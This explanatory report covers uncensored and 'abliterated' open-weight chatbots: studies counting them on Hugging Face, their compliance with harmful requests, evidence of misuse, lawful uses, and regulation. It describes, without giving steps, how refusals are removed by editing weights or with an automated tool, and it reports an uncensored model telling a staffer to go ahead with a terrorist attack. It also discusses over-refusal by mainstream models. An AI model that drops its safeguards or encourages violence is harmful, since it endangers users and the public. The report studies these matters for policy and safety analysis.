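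OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed its plan for an "Adult Mode", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. They feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

Age was the other obstacle. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour instead of demanding identity documents from everyone. This is a filter too, with people in place of messages. The Decoder reports that it took minors for adults in about 12% of cases and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week. If the error rate held for all of them, the number of minors with access to erotic conversations would be

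0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

OpenAI could reduce this by treating everyone it is unsure about as a minor, but then more adults would have to prove their age or go without the feature.

In September 2026, the adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing restrictions on erotic content still applied, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) explained. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date by early December.

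Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened the limits for younger users. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, describes a version that OpenAI began rolling out in August to every user it detects as under 18, which uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the child safety group Common Sense Media tested this version, called it an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas. OpenAI now faces complaints that ChatGPT is too strict for adults and too lax for teenagers. As long as it can't reliably tell the two groups apart, fixing one problem tends to make the other worse.

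### Do mainstream chatbots moralise too much?

Many users complain that mainstream chatbots lecture them. The complaint is partly about tone, and on that point they have a strong case. A model can decline a request in one sentence, and adding a paragraph about respect or responsible choices doesn't make the refusal any safer. OpenAI's graders marked down rambling refusals as early as GPT-4.

The rest concerns what the models refuse, and this depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

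p × M > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + M)

If telling a tasteless joke does about as much harm as wrongly refusing to tell an acceptable one, M equals B, and the chatbot should refuse only when the joke is more likely than not to break the rules. If wrongly answering a question about a pathogen is 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the chatbot should refuse when the probability of harm reaches 0.1%. That policy can be right even though most of the people it turns away will be innocent.

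Providers have evidence that M is sometimes large. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. In March 2026, The Next Web counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family says the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times. These are allegations, but they show why a provider might be wary of dark role-play that would be harmless for most adults, because it often cannot tell from the text which user is in danger.

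None of this justifies the same caution about profanity, satire or crude humour. A setting strict enough for pathogens would be far too strict for these subjects, because a wrong answer usually does little harm, the filters are least accurate there, and the people they wrongly block include the groups that the rules are supposed to protect.

A filter's mistakes also affect the provider differently from everyone else. When ChatGPT wrongly refuses a comedian, the mistake mostly hurts the comedian, while a harmful answer can bring OpenAI a lawsuit and bad headlines. That gives a company reason to refuse more than its users would like. With Grok's images, the incentives favored refusing too little. The pictures harmed the women and children in them, the users who asked for them got what they wanted, and X tightened its limits only after governments and campaigners objected.

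## How many uncensored models are there, and what are they used for?

People who find ChatGPT too strict can choose from thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face. Most of the visible demand is for unrestricted chat, sexual role-play and fiction. Some people also use these models for crime, but nobody knows how many, because most of the models run on private computers.

### Three counts

Three studies have counted these models, all starting with a keyword search of Hugging Face. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched models' names, labels and documentation for words such as "uncensored" and "role-play". For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues also considered how models were made, because a model made by training an uncensored one on data with no refusals is probably uncensored too, even if its page doesn't mention it. For *Uncensored Open-weight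 Models* (2026), the security research firm 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the search results into originals, copies and false hits.

| Study | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | 11,598 models |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 blends of several models |

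Much of the difference comes from copies. Uploaders often quantize somebody else's model and publish the smaller file, and Lin and colleagues count each of these files as a model. These copies make up about three-quarters of their total, which leaves roughly 2,950 other models.

Lin and colleagues also use a broader definition, which includes base models that never had safety training, such as GPT-J, the model Kilcher used to make GPT-4chan.

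The searches also return false hits. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to filter its 17,727 search results and removed 30% of them. Sokhansanj's search probably included some role-play models that still refuse harmful requests. All three counts miss uncensored models if nothing on their pages suggests they are uncensored.

The numbers have risen since. A common label is "abliterated", which means someone has removed a model's refusals by editing its weights directly. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the American radio network NPR, put the number of models with this label at over 6,000 in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026) put it at 8,159 by late September. These counts are raw search results, so they probably include many copies. Even so, uncensored models are a small part of Hugging Face.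 Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than two million on the site at the time.

### Do uncensored models answer everything?

Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered model complied with 39%, which raised the unaltered models' average. GPT-5 graded the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about whether the model had complied in 299. Larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

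The altered models therefore still refused, or wrote nonsense, about one time in five. They complied least in some of the areas that matter for an edgy chatbot. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped material, while for requests for harmful instructions, such as help with a phishing scam, it rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 84 of their uncensored models:

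| Subject of the request | Answers without a refusal |
|---|---|
| Malware | 89% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% |
| Adult content | 40% |

The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases, so a model that lectured the user and then complied would have counted as refusing. That may explain part of the pattern, but Sokhansanj also suggests that people who remove refusals may have little interest in enabling bigotry. A builder who downloads an uncensored model to write insults may therefore find that it still refuses.

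### Why downloads are not users

By September 2025, people had downloaded the models in Sokhansanj's collection 43.1 million times, not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single small model from Alibaba. The total is also a poor guide to how many people were involved.

Hugging Face counts how many times a model is downloaded, which can differ greatly from how many people use it. Someone who rents a new computer every day and downloads the same model to it adds 365 downloads a year. A website that downloads the model once and serves 10,000 people adds one, and someone who copies the file from a friend adds none. Some repositories hide their figures, and Sokhansanj had no figures for about a tenth of the collection. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal figures, which leave out duplicates, and noted that the public ones are less precise.

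The total also depends on which models a researcher includes. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which makes

15,461 × 11,598 ≈ 179 million

or four times Sokhansanj's figure. Ten models account for 85 million of these downloads, and most of the ten are ordinary releases, such as GPT-J, that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

### Copies that outlast the original

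A model on Hugging Face usually starts as one person's upload, and other people then publish compressed copies from their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, but one uploader's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each.

If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies still work. Suppose that the site closes any given account with a probability of 20%. A model on one account then has an 80% chance of staying online. If two other accounts also have copies, and the closures are independent, the chance that at least one copy stays online is

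1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Many people make uncensored models, and 61% of them have published only one, but three accounts published 52% of all the compressed copies. Closing one of those accounts could remove copies of hundreds of models at once. One of the three, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The firm says copies of the models are still available elsewhere, which is likely for many of them, but it doesn't report how many it could still find.

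Uncensored models are also available outside Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other sites. Nobody can count the files people have saved on their own disks.

New uncensored models now appear much faster than they used to. From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 original models a month. Late in 2025, a developer released a free tool that automates the removal of refusals, which had previously taken some expertise. Over the next four and a half months, people published about 338 a month.

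The tool accounts for a little over half of the recent models, or roughly 180 a month. Other or unknown methods account for about 155 a month, also well above 89. Some of these may have been made with the same tool, because many uploaders don't mention how they made a model. But new open-weight models to alter also came out during this period, so automation may not fully explain the increase.

An increase in the number of uncensored models doesn't necessarily mean they are used more. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the number of new projects using uncensored models began to climb in mid-2025, months before the tool came out. 10a Labs links the growth in projects to software that made downloaded models easier to run.

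### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 GitHub projects that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16%, and programs for processing documents another 16%. Sexual role-play and storytelling together made up about 6%. Many of the projects are probably tiny, since they average seven "stars", which are bookmarks from other GitHub users.

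The firm classified 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both lawful and harmful purposes. It doesn't report any as harmless, not even the document processors. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a good deal of legal pornography. The collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were classified as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be other kinds of project.

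An AI model also did the sorting in a single pass, and 10a Labs did not check the labels against human judgements. Errors could have moved the figure in either direction. If b is the true share of malicious projects, t the share of those that the model recognised, and f the share of other projects that it wrongly labelled malicious, then

reported share = tb + f(1 − b)

If t is 90% and f is 10%, a reported share of 25% would mean a true share of about 19%. If t is 70% and f is 2%, the true share would be about 34%.

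Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub projects by hand. They identified 229 that used uncensored models, judged most of them benign, and counted 14, or 6%, as malicious. The researchers classified all 14 as sexual role-play or storytelling, although one imitates Adolf Hitler. That project answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary models refused more than 90% of them. 10a Labs found many more hacking tools, possibly because it searched for types of application as well as model names. The two teams' figures for malicious projects measure different things, and neither is a good estimate of how much crime people commit with these models.

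Commercial websites focus more on sex. Lin and colleagues looked at 188 sites that advertised uncensored chat and identified 52 that ran on uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling, with some offering more than one. Almost half of the 52 sites used models whose licences forbid commercial use.

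The models' pages suggest a similar demand. Uploaders advertised 30% of the models for sexual role-play and 4% for hacking, but only 2% for hateful or insulting speech. People who want a chatbot without limits seem much more interested in romance and pornography than in abuse, though someone can also use a general-purpose model to write insults.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The most direct evidence comes from text that people sent to these models. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) searched for computers whose owners had accidentally left a popular program for running models open to the internet. It found about 400, and 117 exposed the latest request. Only three showed heavy use, and all three ran chatbots for long erotic role-play.

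UpGuard recorded two of these chatbots for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five scenarios described sexual acts involving fictional children. A sample of two is far too small to estimate how common such content is.

Lin and colleagues describe a commercial erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that runs on uncensored models under invented names. Reporters found that some of its role-play prompts described child sexual abuse. The service has banned such prompts and started to delete them, but users have tried to get around the ban.

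Products sold to criminals are the next best evidence. In August 2026, the security company Sophos found an advertisement on a hacking forum for a chatbot "without moral or ethical restrictions" (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). The seller offered subscriptions for $35 to $75 a month and claimed to have an original model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this claim and thought, with low confidence, that the service used one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

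Sophos asked the cheapest version of the service for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It supplied code, but the researchers did not check whether the code worked. This shows that the service will attempt to write malware, but not that customers have used it to attack anyone. Lin and colleagues found 32 forum listings about uncensored models. Most were advertisements, and the rest were instructions and recommendations. The instructions were for people who wanted a free alternative to the paid services, which suggests that some criminals don't need to buy one.

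Forum posts about a person's own activities are weaker evidence, since people boast and lie. WYSU reported that a member of a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. A non-profit that monitors extremism found the post, but that doesn't confirm that the person used such a model, got a correct answer or meant to act on it. When someone on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, another user recommended the tool that automatically removes refusals.

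Journalists' tests show how a model responds to requests, but not what its users ask for. In *Test d'une IA non censurée*, Golberg (2026) put dangerous questions to a model running on a local computer. The model answered with disconcerting ease, sometimes after a token refusal. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at an American counterterrorism research centre, is more worried about the tone of such answers. He told NPR that some altered models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and that this could push an isolated person further. His concern is reasonable, but mainstream models can flatter users too, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

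It is hard to find a completed attack or fraud that investigators have publicly traced to an uncensored model. The best-known lawsuits over users' deaths concern ChatGPT. This doesn't show that uncensored models are safer, because ChatGPT has far more users and OpenAI keeps records that a court can demand. If someone plans a crime with a model on their own laptop, the only record may be on that laptop.

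### Role-play communities and children

Most research on role-play concerns Character.AI, where users create characters for others to talk to. The service has filters against explicit material, so it is not uncensored, but it gives a good picture of what people want from fictional characters. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that over a quarter of the characters in its sample came from existing fandoms, the communities around particular books, shows or games. Some scenarios offered comfort to marginalised people. Others featured troubled relationships between a female user and a male character, much like those in published romance novels.

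*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) covers 5.76 million Character.AI chatbots and what their creators and users write about them online. Users mainly wanted romantic or sexual role-play and stories they could explore. Creators disproportionately made intimate scenarios in which one character has power over the other, sometimes with explicit violence. Dark themes are popular even on a filtered service, so wanting them is weak evidence that someone intends harm. The researchers point out that many users may be young, which makes this material harder to defend.

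eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* has better figures on age. The Australian online safety regulator surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 8% had ever used an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. Character.AI was the most popular, at 5%.

Only 0.4% of the children surveyed, about eight out of 1,950, had used Chub AI. Of the four services eSafety examined, it relied most on altered models. Volunteers had fine-tuned all of its models and shared them on sites such as Hugging Face, though this doesn't necessarily make them uncensored. Among all 2.5 million Australians of that age, 0.4% would be around 10,000, but chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 5,000 to 20,000.

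From July to September 2025, none of the four services had reliable age checks. Chub AI had no dedicated safety staff and did not check the inputs and outputs of all its models. It prohibited sexual material about children but took no action on self-harm. By October it had blocked Australian users. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety and has since stopped offering chat to Australians under 18.

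These failings came from the companies running the services. A children's service could use the same downloaded models with filters and age checks, although it would have to rely heavily on those safeguards. A child who installs an uncensored model on a home computer has neither, and the survey figures don't show how many children do that.

### Lawful uses

Fiction is probably the most common lawful use after sexual role-play between adults, and the two overlap. A novelist may need a convincing racist character or a torture scene uninterrupted by a warning. Mainstream models can write much of this material, but their limits can change mid-project. Uncensored models also appeal to adults who want erotic fiction or role-play, which ChatGPT still restricts.

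Researchers sometimes need a model that will produce harmful text on request. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people create and resist disinformation, had players take part in a forum game with an AI assistant. The study used an uncensored model because the safeguards of many leading models restrict writing disinformation. People who train moderation filters or detoxifiers, as Pletenev and colleagues did, also need realistic examples of abuse.

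Security professionals attack computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They need much the same code as a criminal would, so an ordinary model may refuse to write it. Some providers loosen the limits for vetted professionals, but an independent tester or a student may not qualify. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that models without guardrails are useful for this research and for catching criminals. Hunter added that police could use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

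Teachers can also use uncensored models. In training courses, Guézennec puts the same question to Claude and to an uncensored model so that the class can compare the answers and see what safety training does.

Privacy is a good reason to run a model on your own computer, but not in itself a reason to remove its refusals. A lawyer who doesn't want to send a client's files to OpenAI can use an ordinary open-weight model. The lawyer would have a reason to use an uncensored one if the files described something such as a sexual assault and the ordinary model refused to summarise them. Some of the document-processing projects on GitHub may exist for this reason, though 10a Labs doesn't report their developers' motives.

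Other people object to the limits on principle. The developer of the tool that automatically removes refusals told NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". The developer compares a language model to a search engine, which criminals can use like everyone else. The comparison works fairly well for facts that are easy to look up, but less well for a chatbot that writes a working program or encourages someone's plan over weeks of conversation.

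### What nobody can see

A model running on a private computer needs no internet connection and sends no records to its developer. Hugging Face can see that someone downloaded the file, but not whether they used it to write a novel, to plan a fraud, or not at all.

Researchers can study only what people publish or accidentally expose. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running downloaded models with no provider monitoring them. TechInformed reports that at least 201 of these computers used standard system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety instructions.

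These results don't show that only about one private user in a thousand wants an uncensored chatbot. The researchers could read the system prompts on only some of the computers, and an uncensored model doesn't need a special prompt. People who leave a computer open to the internet may also differ from those who take care to hide what they are doing.

An exposed computer may not be in use. On 94 of the 117 that UpGuard could read, the latest request was blank or the same question about quantum physics, which people use to test whether a model works.

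## Who can limit these chatbots, and should they?

No company or government can switch off every unrestricted chatbot, because many run on private computers. But a model usually passes through several parties before reaching them, and each party can make it harder to find, pay for or offer to the public. These limits are more effective against companies with many customers than against a person who has already saved a copy of the model.

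### The original developer

A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. It can keep them private, leave some material out of the training data, or release the model in stages. In a staged release, people first get partial access, such as through a hosted service. Casper and colleagues point out that during this period the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its safeguards or plans.

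OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version in February. It held back the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, until November because it feared the model would be used for fake news and spam. In August, two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, so the delay gained about six months. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through a service for at least 12 days before publishing the weights, which is long enough to notice some problems but not many.

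After releasing a model, a developer can restrict its use only through the licence. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, prohibits harassment and help with crime. Licences are hard to enforce. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto 4chan in March 2023, a week after the company had begun sharing it with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing the file. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Nearly half of the uncensored chat sites that Lin and colleagues examined were ignoring a ban on commercial use. Builders can also avoid such restrictions without breaking a licence by choosing a model such as gpt-oss, whose Apache licence doesn't restrict what people do with it.

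Restricting American and European developers would leave other sources of models. In the collection that 10a Labs studied, 38% of the uncensored models and copies were derived from Chinese models.

### Sites that host models

Hugging Face can delete a model or make people log in and accept conditions before downloading it, and it did both with GPT-4chan. The conditions are easy to avoid once somebody else has uploaded a copy. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that the copy doesn't necessarily require the login that the original developer asked for.

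What a site displays may matter more than what it deletes. 10a Labs found that 43% of the GitHub projects using uncensored models mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 499 of the 1,643 projects, mainly because Ollama's library lists it and a developer can add it with one command. If Ollama dropped that family, those developers could find another model in an afternoon, but some casual users might not bother.

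Governments can also put pressure on these sites. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. But people elsewhere still alter Chinese models. The share of new uncensored uploads on Hugging Face that were based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025.

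Hugging Face could also close the few accounts that publish about half of the compressed copies. WYSU reports that Philipp Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automates the removal of refusals, is working to keep the tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face take down the models people make with it.

### Hosting and payment companies

The biggest models need rented chips, so the companies that rent out the chips have some influence. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that connects programs to models hosted by many companies. That could be because the hosting companies are cautious, demand is low, or both.

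Smaller services can profit by offering chat that the large ones restrict. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own uncensored model and charges as little as $0.20 per million input tokens for uncensored chat. The company also resells mainstream models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the providers of those models could threaten to end its access. Such a threat might change what the company sells, but volunteers have already made 73 copies of the commissioned model.

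Cutting off card payments is more effective because most businesses can't easily do without them. In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai lost its card processor in a dispute over explicit material, although it had recently tightened its rules. It turned to cryptocurrency and other ways to pay. Two months later, under pressure from payment companies, the game shop Itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search results, many of them lawful. Payment companies have little reason to work out which sexual content is legal or valuable, and creators usually can't appeal to a court or regulator. Payment companies are therefore poor judges of erotic fiction, though they may be useful against shops that sell scam tools.

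Somebody who downloads a free model and runs it at home doesn't need a payment company at all.

### App stores

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can install. In April 2024, after an investigation by the news site 404 Media, Apple removed three apps that advertised fake nude images of real people.

An unrestricted chatbot can avoid this review by running as a website or inside a messaging app. In the 10a Labs collection, 110 projects connect to Telegram, where the user doesn't have to install anything new. Both stores also carry general-purpose apps that run downloaded models. Such an app may contain nothing objectionable when Apple reviews it, and the user can add an uncensored model later.

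### The deployer

The deployer is closest to the users and can set age limits, install filters and ban people. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to anyone under 18. A teenager who wanted to continue could lie about their age or move to a service with looser rules.

Other deployers advertise chatbots without limits. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) describes a Californian start-up that promises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026, the start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had released the original that month. The start-up could still monitor its customers, but refusing any of their requests would go against what it advertises.

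### What the law requires

Most of the law on chatbots concerns services and illegal content. It seldom asks whether a model refuses.

#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation but still need the policy and the summary. They lose this exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put it below the threshold.

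A person who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 draw the line at a third of the computing that went into the original. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example took 1.5 × 10²³ operations to pretrain, so the line would be

1.5 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 5 × 10²² operations

Fine-tuning that model on 10,000 conversations took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, about 100,000 times less. Hardly anyone who makes an edgy or uncensored model will come near the threshold. The Commission uses computing as a rough measure of how much somebody has changed a model, but it is a bad measure of changes to safeguards, because a tiny amount of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals.

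Since August 2026, a separate rule has required companies that offer chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause serious harm. Both rules still apply if the system has an open-source licence. Someone who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer under the Act.

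#### California

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, as well as video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss self-harm or sex. The foul-mouthed pirate could fall under the law if it remembers returning users and acts as their friend.

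Operators must say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human, and they must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to stop it from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. These rules do not prevent a chatbot from being rude or erotic with adults. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

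#### Britain

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot service if users can share content with one another, if it searches several websites, or if it produces pornographic images. It therefore covers a site where people publish characters for others to talk to. A private text conversation with a single chatbot can fall outside the Act, and the Act's age-check rules for pornography publishers exclude text-only material. In February 2026 the government promised to apply the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

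The law on images of child sexual abuse is much stricter. It is a crime to make or possess a realistic one, whether a camera or an AI model produced it. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, also contains an offence of possessing, making or supplying an AI tool designed to create such images. This offence covers the tool itself, so it can apply to an unused model file on a private computer.

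#### Hobbyists, companies and private users

| | Hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model | Company that runs a public chatbot | Person who runs a chatbot in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Almost never counts as the model's provider | Must disclose that the chatbot is a machine and must not exploit vulnerable people | No deployer duties for purely personal use |
| California's SB 243 | Probably no duties unless they also run the chatbot for others | Duties apply if it is a companion chatbot | No duties |
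| UK Online Safety Act | Usually no duties for the file alone | Duties depend on sharing, search and pornographic images | No duties |
| UK law on abuse images | Making or sharing them is a crime | Making or sharing them is a crime | Making or possessing them is a crime |

Ordinary criminal law also applies to all three. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to help with fraud and gives it to a fraudster can be prosecuted even though the AI Act doesn't apply.

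#### Bills in the US Congress

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) hosted a demonstration at which NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre where Samuel Hunter works, showed uncensored models to members of Congress. One congressman who attended said the software was available on a "black market", but WYSU points out that people get it openly from Hugging Face and GitHub.

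The bills closest to the subject would have the government gather information. U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess how terrorists use generative AI. The bill reached the Senate on 20 November 2025, according to Congress Docket (2025). Two senators introduced a bill with the same purpose in June 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4762* (2026), and it went to a committee.

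Other proposals would give the government more power over large developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order major companies to shut down, suspend or slow advanced models that it considers an unacceptable risk, and would require the companies to keep the technical ability to do so, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Zhipu or OpenAI could switch off its own service, but not the copies of its models that other people have downloaded.

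A power to block a model before its release would come early enough to make a difference. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines such a power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws. The bill might keep a dangerous American model from being published, but it couldn't recall a foreign one. An earlier draft of a federal law, however, would have left state laws on companion chatbots unaffected, according to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

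Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins. The First Amendment, which protects most offensive speech, would also be a serious obstacle to a law against rude or offensive chatbots as such.

The broadest option would be to limit open-weight models altogether. In *ai safety*, a collection of critical posts on the site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) recounts how the Trump administration considered this in July 2026 and Nvidia organised an open letter against it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late. Anthropic, which has released no open-weight model, didn't sign, though it said it opposed a ban. Masnick thinks Anthropic's preferred rules would ban whatever makes such models useful. Commercial interests may explain some of these positions, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic loses business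 to those models.

### The case for uncensored models

The best-known defence of uncensored models is *Uncensored Models*, a 2023 essay by Eric Hartford, who makes them. Hartford concedes that it is good for popular public chatbots to resist answering dangerous questions, but he gives four reasons why people should have the right to other models as well.

The first is cultural difference. Many open-weight models in 2023 were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Hartford thought they had picked up American popular values and a progressive bias from them. Hartford wrote that "every demographic and interest group deserves their model". Chinese models, which have their own limits, have since become a common starting point. Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* cites DeepSeek's refusals to answer politically sensitive questions and argues that training any model to withhold content is a form of censorship.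 Whether or not that word fits, a government can use the techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make bombs to stop it from discussing a massacre.

Removing refusals only partly answers this. An uncensored model reverts to whatever views its training text made likely, rather than becoming a Muslim or conservative model. A reader commenting under the essay adds that anyone who removes "biased" answers has to decide which ones are biased, and may just replace OpenAI's bias with their own.

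Hartford would presumably reply with another of the four reasons, composability, the idea that people should start from a model without built-in limits and add the ones they want. That makes sense for a builder with unusual needs, but it doesn't strictly require removing the limits from a finished chatbot. Many developers publish base models that have had no safety training, and a deployer can add a filter that follows their own policy. Starting from a chatbot with its limits removed is mostly more convenient, because it has already been trained to hold a conversation.

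The essay also defends specific uses, including novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and research out of curiosity. These are good reasons, and over-refusal tests show that stricter models refuse legitimate requests. Hartford goes too far in saying that knowledge itself is not illegal. That is broadly true in the United States but not always in Britain, where the law restricts information useful to terrorists.

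The remaining reason is ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want", Hartford writes, comparing a model to a toaster, a car and a knife. This is persuasive for a person who writes something offensive and keeps it at home, but much less so for a company that offers the same model to thousands of strangers. The essay's concession about public chatbots suggests that Hartford recognises the difference. Unlike a knife, a chatbot can also encourage its owner to hurt someone.

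Weidmann is more concerned with power. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". There is some evidence for his view, since OpenAI and Anthropic already offer looser limits only to selected organisations. But those organisations also get stronger models than anyone can download. And an ordinary open-weight model already lets its owner do most writing, programming and document analysis without a company's permission. Removing its refusals adds the subjects it declines, which matters a great deal to a security researcher but very little to most other people.

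### The case against them

A chatbot can insult or defraud far more people in a day than a person can, because it can write to thousands, adapt each message to its reader and run all night. Kilcher's bots flooded a busy forum using a model far weaker than the ones people can download now.

Uncensored chatbots can encourage an attack as well as explain how to carry one out. When NCITE (2026) returned to Congress on 1 September, a congressional staffer asked an uncensored model how to carry out a terrorist attack and then whether to go ahead. It answered, "Yes, you should". The staffer had no such plan, and one exchange at a demonstration can't show how often this happens or whether it would sway anybody. Encouragement is still worse than instructions, because friends, a doctor or even ChatGPT might object if a lonely person told them of such a plan, and this chatbot raised no objection.

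NCITE also says that no one, including the police, can trace private conversations with these models. That is a little too strong, because investigators may find saved chats on the computer after an arrest.

The third objection is that nobody can undo a release. If a chatbot causes harm at a rate h and its provider withdraws it after a time t, the total is roughly

h × t

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within a few days, but no developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The harm may fade as people switch to better models, but the developer can't decide when. Wrongly releasing a model therefore does more harm than wrongly delaying it, provided the delay is short.

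Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Independent researchers need open-weight models for their work. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the best of its day.

### What does an unrestricted chatbot add?

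In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people can already do with other technology. Evidence that a chatbot can write something harmful doesn't establish how much risk it adds. A researcher first identifies a threat, then works out how often it already occurs and how well existing defences handle it. With that baseline, the researcher can measure what the model adds and how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and should state the assumptions behind the estimate.

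Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier research on misuse and found that most of it had skipped some of these steps. For example, researchers might show that a model gives information about a pathogen without checking whether a search engine gives the same information.

Suppose that N₀ people attempt some crime without the chatbot and a share p₀ succeed, and that these become N₁ and p₁ once the chatbot exists. The marginal harm is

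N₁p₁ − N₀p₀

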